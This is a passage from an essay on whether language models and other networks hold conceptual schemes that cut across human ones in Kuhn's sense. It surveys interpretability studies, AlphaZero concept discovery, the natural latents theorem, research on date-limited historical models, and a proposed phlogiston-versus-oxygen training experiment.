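| Description | Total penalty (in units of λ) | Total active features |
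|---|---|---|
| A Ptolemaic-only feature for seven bodies and a Copernican-only feature for six | 7 + 6 = 13 | 7 + 6 = 13 |
| A shared feature for five bodies, a Ptolemaic-only feature for the Sun and Moon, and a Copernican-only feature for the Earth | 5 × 2 + 2 + 1 = 13 | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 |

The ordinary loss penalises both descriptions equally, but BatchTopK favours the second because it limits the number of active features. A researcher who read the resulting dictionary would see a shared concept of a planet with a few additions on each side. So BatchTopK, which is better at avoiding false differences, would hide the only kind of difference that Kuhn cared about.

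Cross-cutting kinds would still be detectable. In the Ptolemaic network, the feature for the Sun and Moon would point in the same direction as the shared planet feature, because the network treats all seven bodies alike. The feature for the Earth would do the same in the Copernican network. Researchers could therefore look for shared features where each model also has a feature of its own pointing in the same direction. If only one model had such an extra feature, one kind would contain the other. Minder and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their crosscoder, which cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has come to respond to different inputs.

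### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, is a more promising place to look for unfamiliar concepts because it learned by playing against itself. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many human chess concepts in its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that people don't have.

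They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with weaker lines it had considered. For each concept, they looked for a vector v with as few non-zero entries as possible that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activation vector along the preferred line and z⁻ the one along a weaker line. Such a vector stands for something that the better plan has more of. They also reversed the inequality to find things that the better plan avoids.

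The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating it. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To measure novelty, they then ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. A concept's novelty score is the error in rebuilding its vector from the human games' directions minus the error in rebuilding it from the AlphaZero games' directions.

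Suppose the vector is (1, 2, 2), the human games vary along the first two coordinates, and AlphaZero's games vary along the last two. Reconstructing the vector from the human directions loses the final 2, an error of 2² = 4, and reconstructing it from AlphaZero's loses the 1, an error of 1² = 1. The score is the difference, 4 − 1 = 3. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1% of concepts.

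This measures novelty relative to games as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster may know an idea but seldom have a chance to play it. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gave AlphaZero's directions some advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and went on to new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or explanations for the concepts. The table counts an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

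| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The study had no comparison group that studied unrelated positions, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think such experienced players are less prone to it.

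In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position, which made it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen, though many people would have kept it. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, and the researchers describe the discovered concepts as unusual combinations of familiar ideas. Combining two kinds divides each more finely, as "bird of prey" picks out some of the birds and some of the predators.

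The concept conflicts with the usual advice not to exchange a queen for a knight and a bishop, but this advice is a rule of thumb, and players can keep it while learning another exception. The researchers also admit that it is hard to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common, so nobody can yet check whether the concept cuts across a human one. The grandmasters' progress doesn't show that the concept is translatable, because on Kuhn's view people can learn even untranslatable kinds from examples.

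### When a concept is guaranteed to carry over

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when someone can be sure that another mind's model contains the information in one of their own concepts. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who both try to explain two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each uses a latent variable, which is a quantity the agent doesn't observe directly. Alice's is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ.

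The theorem assumes that the agents make the same predictions about these observations, even if they disagree about others:

P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model)

It also assumes mediation, which means that each agent's latent variable explains everything the two sets of observations have in common. Once we know its value, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

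Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant. Redundancy means that either set of observations is enough to work out its value:

Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

In the exact case, Bob's value must determine Alice's. If it left both 0 and 1 possible for Alice's variable, X₁ would sometimes imply 0 while X₂ implied 1, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's value. But redundancy requires that they always agree. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable. Both satisfy mediation, so Alice's variable has to be computable from each of them.

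Take a coin of unknown bias, and let X₁ and X₂ be two runs of 1,000 flips. While we don't know the bias, each run gives us information about the other. If the first has 700 heads, we should estimate the bias at about 0.70 and expect the second to have between about 660 and 740. If we then learn that the bias is exactly 0.7, we expect about 700 heads in the second run whatever happened in the first, so the bias satisfies mediation.

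Redundancy holds only approximately, because each run's estimate of the bias is typically off by one or two percentage points. Rounding the bias would make the runs agree more often, but a very coarse value would no longer explain everything they have in common. If Bob describes the coin by how far its centre of mass is from the middle, and that distance determines the chance of heads, Alice can compute the bias from his description.

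Wentworth and Lorell work through a simpler case numerically, in which the redundant variable is whether most flips in a run are heads. With a bias of 0.7, both runs will almost certainly have a majority of heads. If the bias is 0.5, knowing the majority in one run doesn't help predict the majority in the other, so one bit of uncertainty remains. When every bias is equally likely at the start, few coins are close enough to 0.5 for this to matter, and the average uncertainty is only 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

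Two agents who both use natural latents for the same observations can compute each other's variables. If only one agent's variable is natural, that agent can compute it from the other's, but the other agent may not be able to compute theirs from the natural one. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that scientists who use natural latents can expect their concepts to survive in later theories, as long as the new theory makes the same predictions about the relevant observations and explains what those observations have in common.

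If the conditions fail, the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation, but one may still be possible. A natural latent doesn't always exist, since two sets of observations may have something in common that can't be determined from either set alone. A network may also have no internal variable that satisfies mediation. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that some function from one variable to the other exists, and that function could be very complicated.

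This is less than Kuhn meant by translation. Suppose a Ptolemaic and a Copernican model predict the same positions for every body in the sky, and one year of observations is enough to show which bodies wander among the stars. Any variable that explains what the observations from two different years have in common must then determine which bodies are planets in the Ptolemaic sense, so a Copernican can compute the list. But the Copernican still can't adopt the Ptolemaic kind "planet", because it carries expectations that conflict with those of the Copernican kind. If the conflict affects predictions about the observations in question, the two models don't meet the theorem's first condition. If it doesn't, the theorem may apply, but it only covers the transfer of information and doesn't resolve the conflict.

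### Whether any reported difference cuts across

None of these studies has established a difference of the kind Kuhn described. Some mismatches between dictionaries are finer divisions, such as the two separate features Ognev and colleagues found for the word "United". Others are different choices of axes for the same region. The political features are at most additions, and the chess concepts look like finer divisions.

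This is weak evidence that cross-cutting kinds are absent, because the usual measures would not reveal them. Ognev and colleagues listed the 50 tokens that activated each shared feature most strongly in each model, and typically about 31 were on all four lists. The other 19 or so don't show that the models' kinds cut across each other, because any two different lists of 50 must each contain something the other lacks, even if one underlying kind contains the other. To find out whether the kinds cross-cut, researchers would have to decide where each kind ends, count its members outside the lists, and test whether the models make conflicting predictions about the members the two kinds share.

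They would also need models with a reason to differ. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, propose building communities of AI systems that develop mathematics with different concepts and standards, and then comparing the results. This fits Kuhn's view that a lexicon belongs to a community, and such communities might develop kinds that cut across ours. But it is only a proposal so far, and it doesn't include a method for distinguishing such kinds from additions to ours.

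## Whether a model trained on rival theories has one scheme or many

A single large language model may have learned the theories on both sides of a scientific revolution. Its training text includes works by Joseph Priestley, who called the gas he had isolated "dephlogisticated air", and by Antoine Lavoisier, who renamed it oxygen and denied that phlogiston existed. Current models can write a plausible paragraph in the style of either chemist.

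The two chemists sorted substances into different kinds as well as giving them different names. On the phlogiston theory, a metal consists of phlogiston and a calx, the powder that remains after the metal burns or rusts, so the calx is simpler than the metal. Lavoisier held that the metal is an element and the calx a compound of the metal with oxygen. Both sides counted lime as simple. Lime therefore belongs to both kinds of "simple substance", while the calx of mercury belongs only to the phlogiston theory's kind and mercury only to Lavoisier's.

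A model that can write about both chemistries might work in any of three ways:

1. One scheme: the model sorts substances in one way, probably the modern one, and stores the older theory as facts about what people used to write. This would suit Davidson, who remarked that Kuhn describes old science in modern terms.
2. Many lexicons: the model has both sets of kinds, keeps them apart, and the context selects one, as with Kuhn's bilinguals.
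3. No scheme: the model has only a large number of separate regularities about which words follow which in which sort of text.

These hypotheses predict different activations:

| Hypothesis | "Dephlogisticated air" in a text by Priestley | "Mass" in texts from 1880 and 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| One scheme | Middle layers treat it as oxygen, and late layers restore the old wording | The same laws guide both continuations, and only the wording differs |
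| Many lexicons | Middle layers group it with other airs by how much phlogiston they contain | Mass is always conserved in one text and exchangeable with energy in the other |
| No scheme | Its vector resembles those of phrases that appear in similar sentences | Differences depend on the nearby words and don't carry over to new problems |

The many-lexicon hypothesis requires words to change position relative to one another when the context changes, and the new arrangement to affect what the model predicts. A change in a word's vector isn't enough, because almost every word's vector changes with context. Suppose an eighteenth-century passage adds (0, 6) to every vector in a layer. The vectors for "calx" and "metal" both move by 6, and the distances between the words in the passage stay the same.

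### One model, several languages

Most of the evidence on how one model handles several vocabularies comes from work on ordinary languages. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model maps different languages into one shared space, does most of its computing there, and converts the result into the right language in its last layers. They ran 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences through four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each layer, they took the cosine between the two sentences' vectors and subtracted the average for unmatched pairs. Translations had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers.

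They also used a method called the logit lens to check which words the middle layers' activations were closest to. A language model turns its final activation vector into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies the same step to earlier layers. When Llama 3 processed 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, the early layers did no better than chance at predicting the next word in either language. After layer 17 and until layer 31, near the end of the model, the English translation of the next word had a higher probability than the Chinese word.

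The sharing went beyond matching words, since the vector for "5+3" was closer to the one for "two plus six" than to those for sums with other values. When Wu and colleagues altered the shared space using English words, the models' output for other kinds of input changed predictably, so the later layers evidently use that space.

If theories work like languages, then when a model continues a passage by Priestley, its middle-layer representations should be closest to "oxygen" just before it writes "dephlogisticated air". This would be weak evidence for a single scheme, because the two terms refer to the same gas. The model could still group that gas with others by their phlogiston content. Carey's objection to translating Priestley phrase by phrase applies here too.

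The leading language depended on the training text. Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, showed the reverse pattern: its middle layers were closer to Chinese words when the input was English. BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mixture of languages, had no clear leading language, although it also gave translations similar vectors. So if a model does describe Priestley in Lavoisier's terms, it is probably because most of the chemistry in its training text is modern. A model trained mainly on the phlogiston literature might describe Lavoisier in Priestley's terms.

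English and Chinese speakers share nearly all the kinds in such sentences, and the translators had already found a match for each one. The results are good evidence that a model can separate a category from the words for it, but they provide little evidence about what a model does when categories conflict.

### New relations between old words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether a prompt can override the relations between words that a model learned in training. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by moving from each word to a random neighbour on the grid, but the prompt did not mention the grid.

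After enough steps, the model's average vectors for the words formed the grid. In a version with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as one would expect of two fruits, but almost opposite each other in layer 26, where the ring had put them. To measure the change, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between all pairs of words that were neighbours on the grid or ring:

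E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here h is a word's average vector, and A is 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs. This total reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting permitted next words. The model's accuracy rose along a different curve from that of a program that repeats pairs it has already seen, so the model wasn't just copying earlier steps.

The researchers also put the days of the week, which models already arrange in a circle, on a ring in a shuffled order. The ordinary order remained in the two directions along which the vectors varied most, and the shuffled ring appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the shuffled order.

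As an invented example, suppose the ordinary week forms a circle of radius 3 in two dimensions, and a shuffled week that takes every third day (Monday, Thursday, Sunday and so on) forms a circle of radius 1 in two others. Across all four dimensions, Monday is nearer to Tuesday than to Thursday, with distances of about 3.0 and 5.9. But in the two dimensions of the shuffled week, Monday is nearer to Thursday, with distances of about 0.9 to Thursday and 1.6 to Tuesday. A later layer can follow either order by using the right pair of dimensions.

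This makes the many-lexicon hypothesis more plausible, since one layer can hold two arrangements of the same words and the context can determine which one affects the output. It also means that a researcher who compared overall distances might detect only the arrangement from modern chemistry when the model processes a passage by Priestley, even if a weaker one determined the next word.

But a ring of days is not a lexicon, because its order supports only predictions about which day comes next and includes no laws about what the days are like. The model also built the ring from the prompt, whereas a stored phlogiston lexicon would have to come from training. In principle, a model without a stored phlogiston lexicon could build a temporary one from a few pages of Priestley.

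### Conversations and role play

Context can also change which statements a model represents as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They gave the model yes/no questions, each followed by either "yes" or "no", and the probe learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Telling the model it was "opposite day" reversed the first probe's results, perhaps because it had detected the expected answer rather than the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and used the resulting probe for the main tests.

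The researchers subtracted the probe's score for the incorrect answer to each question from its score for the correct one, then added up the differences to get a margin. A negative margin means the incorrect answers scored higher in total. They then inserted a prewritten conversation, as if Gemma had taken part in it, in which an AI system discusses its own consciousness. The margin for questions about consciousness became negative, while the margin for basic science stayed roughly the same. A conversation in which the AI system describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god had a similar effect.

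Gemma's accuracy changed in the same selective way:

| Questions | No conversation | After the conversation on consciousness | After the conversation on chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Like Kuhn's incommensurability, the change is local, but it affects the model's answers rather than how it sorts things into kinds. A model could reverse its answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious sensations) without grouping anything differently. Lampinen and colleagues show that how a model marks statements as true or false can change with the conversation, so researchers cannot test the one-scheme hypothesis simply by checking whether the model marks Priestley's statements as false while it writes them.

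They explain the reversals as role play, an idea they take from a 2023 article by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds. On this view, the model's representations adjust to the character it is producing, and its beliefs, if it has any, need not change. Two further results support this explanation. When the script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's results switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. The results changed much less when Gemma had apparently written a science-fiction story on request, even one about a conscious language model.

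Role play could explain how a model writes as Priestley without converting to the phlogiston theory. It is less clearly an alternative to the many-lexicon hypothesis, because Kuhn's historian doesn't believe in phlogiston either and uses the old kinds only to say what a believer would say. An actor with a good script doesn't need to know any chemistry, but one who has to improvise Priestley's opinion of a new gas needs some way of working it out. The role-play explanation doesn't settle whether the model does this with Priestley's kinds or modern ones.

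Some evidence suggests that current models imitate historical writers as outsiders would. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu et al., 2026) asked models 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930, to be answered as a writer in a specified setting would. GPT-6 Astra scored 93 out of 100 at filling gaps in period texts and 96 on knowledge and inference, but only 71 at writing new passages, on a scale where genuine passages average 90. The models overdid the period features. Characters in their nineteenth-century dialogue said "thee" and "thou" in the wrong places, and the women were too pious. When the reasoning models in the test, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, saw the genuine answer beside their own poor one, each picked out the genuine one 71 to 84% of the time.

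This fits a model that has a modern scheme and a list of how old writing differs from it. It could also be a stylistic fault unrelated to kinds. Giving GPT-5.4 the wrong historical setting lowered its score for new passages from 68 to 54, so it does adapt to the setting. The test does not show whether it adapts its categories or only its tone and opinions.

### Models that stop at a date

A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date provides a single-period comparison. If a modern model writing as a physicist of 1900 groups things the same way as a model trained only on text up to then, this supports the many-lexicon hypothesis. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that no prompt removes what a modern model has learned about later events, so prompting alone cannot provide the comparison. Their Ranke-4B models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. They write that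 such models reproduce a period's beliefs more reliably than prompted modern models, but give no figures.

*A Language Model from 1913* compares several of these models on historical events. The answers counted as correct only if they gave the right year and some accurate detail that was not in the question:

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Events recalled from before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
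| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.3 billion | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0% |

The models are mostly weak, partly because they were trained on small collections of text. Mr. Chatterbox was trained on 28,035 books, or about 2.9 billion tokens, according to Willison, while talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens. If a small model fails to connect "mass" with "weight", it may have a different lexicon, but it may just as well have learned too little to have one.

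Talkie and its modern counterpart allow a fairer comparison, since they have the same design but different training text. Underwood and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to genuine period answers and to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie rated the genuine answer most probable in 39.5% of the gap-filling questions, and its counterpart did so in 18.2%. For longer passages, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%. Part of this difference must come from style. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that rewriting questions about everyday activities in old-fashioned prose, while keeping the activities much the same, raised TypewriterLM's accuracy from 36% to 40% and lowered that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, from 66% to 54%. A test for conceptual schemes would therefore have to use the same style for all models.

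The same paper comes closest to testing kinds with a small probe of TypewriterLM's vocabulary. The researchers asked the model to define nine words whose meanings changed with industrialisation. It defined "train" as a line of cars behind a locomotive and "wheel" as a disc that a locomotive turns, but "coach" as a vehicle with two horses and "matches" as the act of matching. Because the researchers asked one question per word, the probe shows only that the model can produce senses from different periods.

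A cutoff date does not limit a model's training text to one period's theories. TypewriterLM's training text begins in 1700 and includes papers from the Royal Society, where Priestley published, so it may contain both phlogiston and oxygen chemistry. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* compares ordinary language models to palimpsests, manuscripts in which older writing remains under the new. The comparison also fits many date-limited models. *GPT-1905* is a better candidate for testing the word "mass", since its cutoff falls just before Einstein published special relativity. But its training text covers Lorentz's theory of the electron, and physicists working on that theory were already discussing electrons whose mass grows with speed.

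Modern text gets into the training data by several routes. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one has some knowledge of the United Nations. TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. The researchers traced this to a series of reports on mineral resources, all of which the library had dated 1882, the year of the first volume. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900 also learned from some later text. Training a model to converse can add more, because developers often use a modern model as teacher or judge. After such training, one version of talkie began to answer in lists, like a web article.

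The measured leaks are small. Date-limited models recalled at most 0.1% of later events by the strict standard and 0.9% by a looser one. But a little text can teach a model a new kind. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a set of Polish models with a 1918 cutoff, estimates that up to 0.38% of their text comes from translations and works by people who lived past that date. That is up to about 12 million of 3.1 billion words, enough to fill a hundred physics textbooks. Leaks make a period model more like a modern one, so they would tend to hide a difference between schemes.

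Transcription errors can distort the comparison in either direction. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The resulting gaps in a model's knowledge could be mistaken for differences in the kinds it recognizes. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts, which could hide real differences.

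### A proposed experiment

None of these studies tests the three hypotheses against one another. The experiment that follows is a proposal for doing so. Since there is probably too little eighteenth-century chemistry to train a capable model, it would start with artificial text. Researchers would invent several hundred substances and have a program describe every reaction twice, once by the phlogiston theory and once by Lavoisier's. They would add the same ordinary text on other subjects to every collection and train four types of network, each from several random starting points:

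| Network | Chemistry in its training text |
|---|---|
| Old | phlogiston accounts only |
| New | Lavoisier's accounts only |
| Mixed | half of each |
| Reworded | Lavoisier's accounts only, half of them with old terms substituted word for word |

The reworded network has two vocabularies for one set of kinds. It is a check that the tests do not register a difference in words as a difference in schemes.

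The invented substances would come in four equally large classes, modelled on real ones:

| Class | Simple in the old theory | Simple in the new theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earths, such as lime | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Calxes | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Metals | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Other compounds, such as chalk | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The products add up to zero, so knowing whether a substance is simple in one theory doesn't help predict whether it is simple in the other. Researchers can therefore remove one grouping from the activations without automatically removing the other. A network with only the new grouping could still work out the old answers by reversing the new ones for metals and calxes.

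The main test would introduce new substances in neutral terms, for example as shiny and leaving a white powder when burnt. The mixed network would then continue a phlogiston text about each one and, in doing so, classify it as simple or compound. Researchers would repeat the test after erasing the direction for Lavoisier's grouping from the middle layers. Guessing gives 50%, so the hypotheses predict roughly these results:

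| Hypothesis | Correct phlogiston answers | After the erasure |
|---|---|---|
| One scheme (Lavoisier's) | well above 50% | about 50% |
| Many lexicons | well above 50% | almost unchanged |
| No scheme | about 50% | about 50% |

To complete the comparison, researchers would erase the old grouping and test the network's answers in Lavoisier's texts. If the network has one scheme, only one of the two erasures should damage both sets of answers. Varying the mixture of training texts would show which theory supplies that scheme. If the pattern that Wu and colleagues found for Chinese and English also holds for theories, a network trained on 90% phlogiston texts should describe Lavoisier in phlogiston terms.

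A network could appear to have many lexicons without having any. It might recognise the four classes by their appearance and store two lists of labels for them, and erasing one list would not affect the other. To rule this out, researchers could shift the vector for a calx from "simple" to "compound" in a phlogiston text and check whether the network's answers to other questions change, such as whether heating the calx with charcoal adds something to it or takes something away. These answers should change along with the label if the network has a lexicon with laws, but not if it only has two lists.

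Researchers would compare the mixed network with the old and new networks, each trained on a single period. They would train a map from each single-period network to the mixed one using only the other subjects, to keep chemistry out of the training, and then apply the map to the vectors for the substances. If the mixed network has two lexicons, its vectors for the substances should match the old network's mapped vectors in phlogiston texts and the new network's in Lavoisier's texts.

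To check the effect of role play, the same tests could use an unsigned phlogiston text, a request to write as a phlogiston chemist, and a story about such a chemist. If the old grouping guided the answers only after the request, the role would do more than select a lexicon that the network uses anyway.

If the tests worked on artificial chemistry, researchers could repeat them on "mass" by training one network on physics from before 1900, another on later physics, and a third on both. Suppose two lumps of one kilogram each collide head-on at 60% of the speed of light and stick together. The combined lump has a mass of 2 kilograms in Newton's theory and 2 ÷ √(1 − 0.6²) = 2.5 kilograms in Einstein's. Existing models trained only on text from before a certain date probably couldn't do this calculation reliably, so the questions would have to be simpler, such as whether a sealed box of gas gains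 any mass when it gets hotter. Each network would also have to pass a test on ordinary mechanics first, because a wrong answer from a network that never learned what mass is would not be evidence of a Newtonian scheme.
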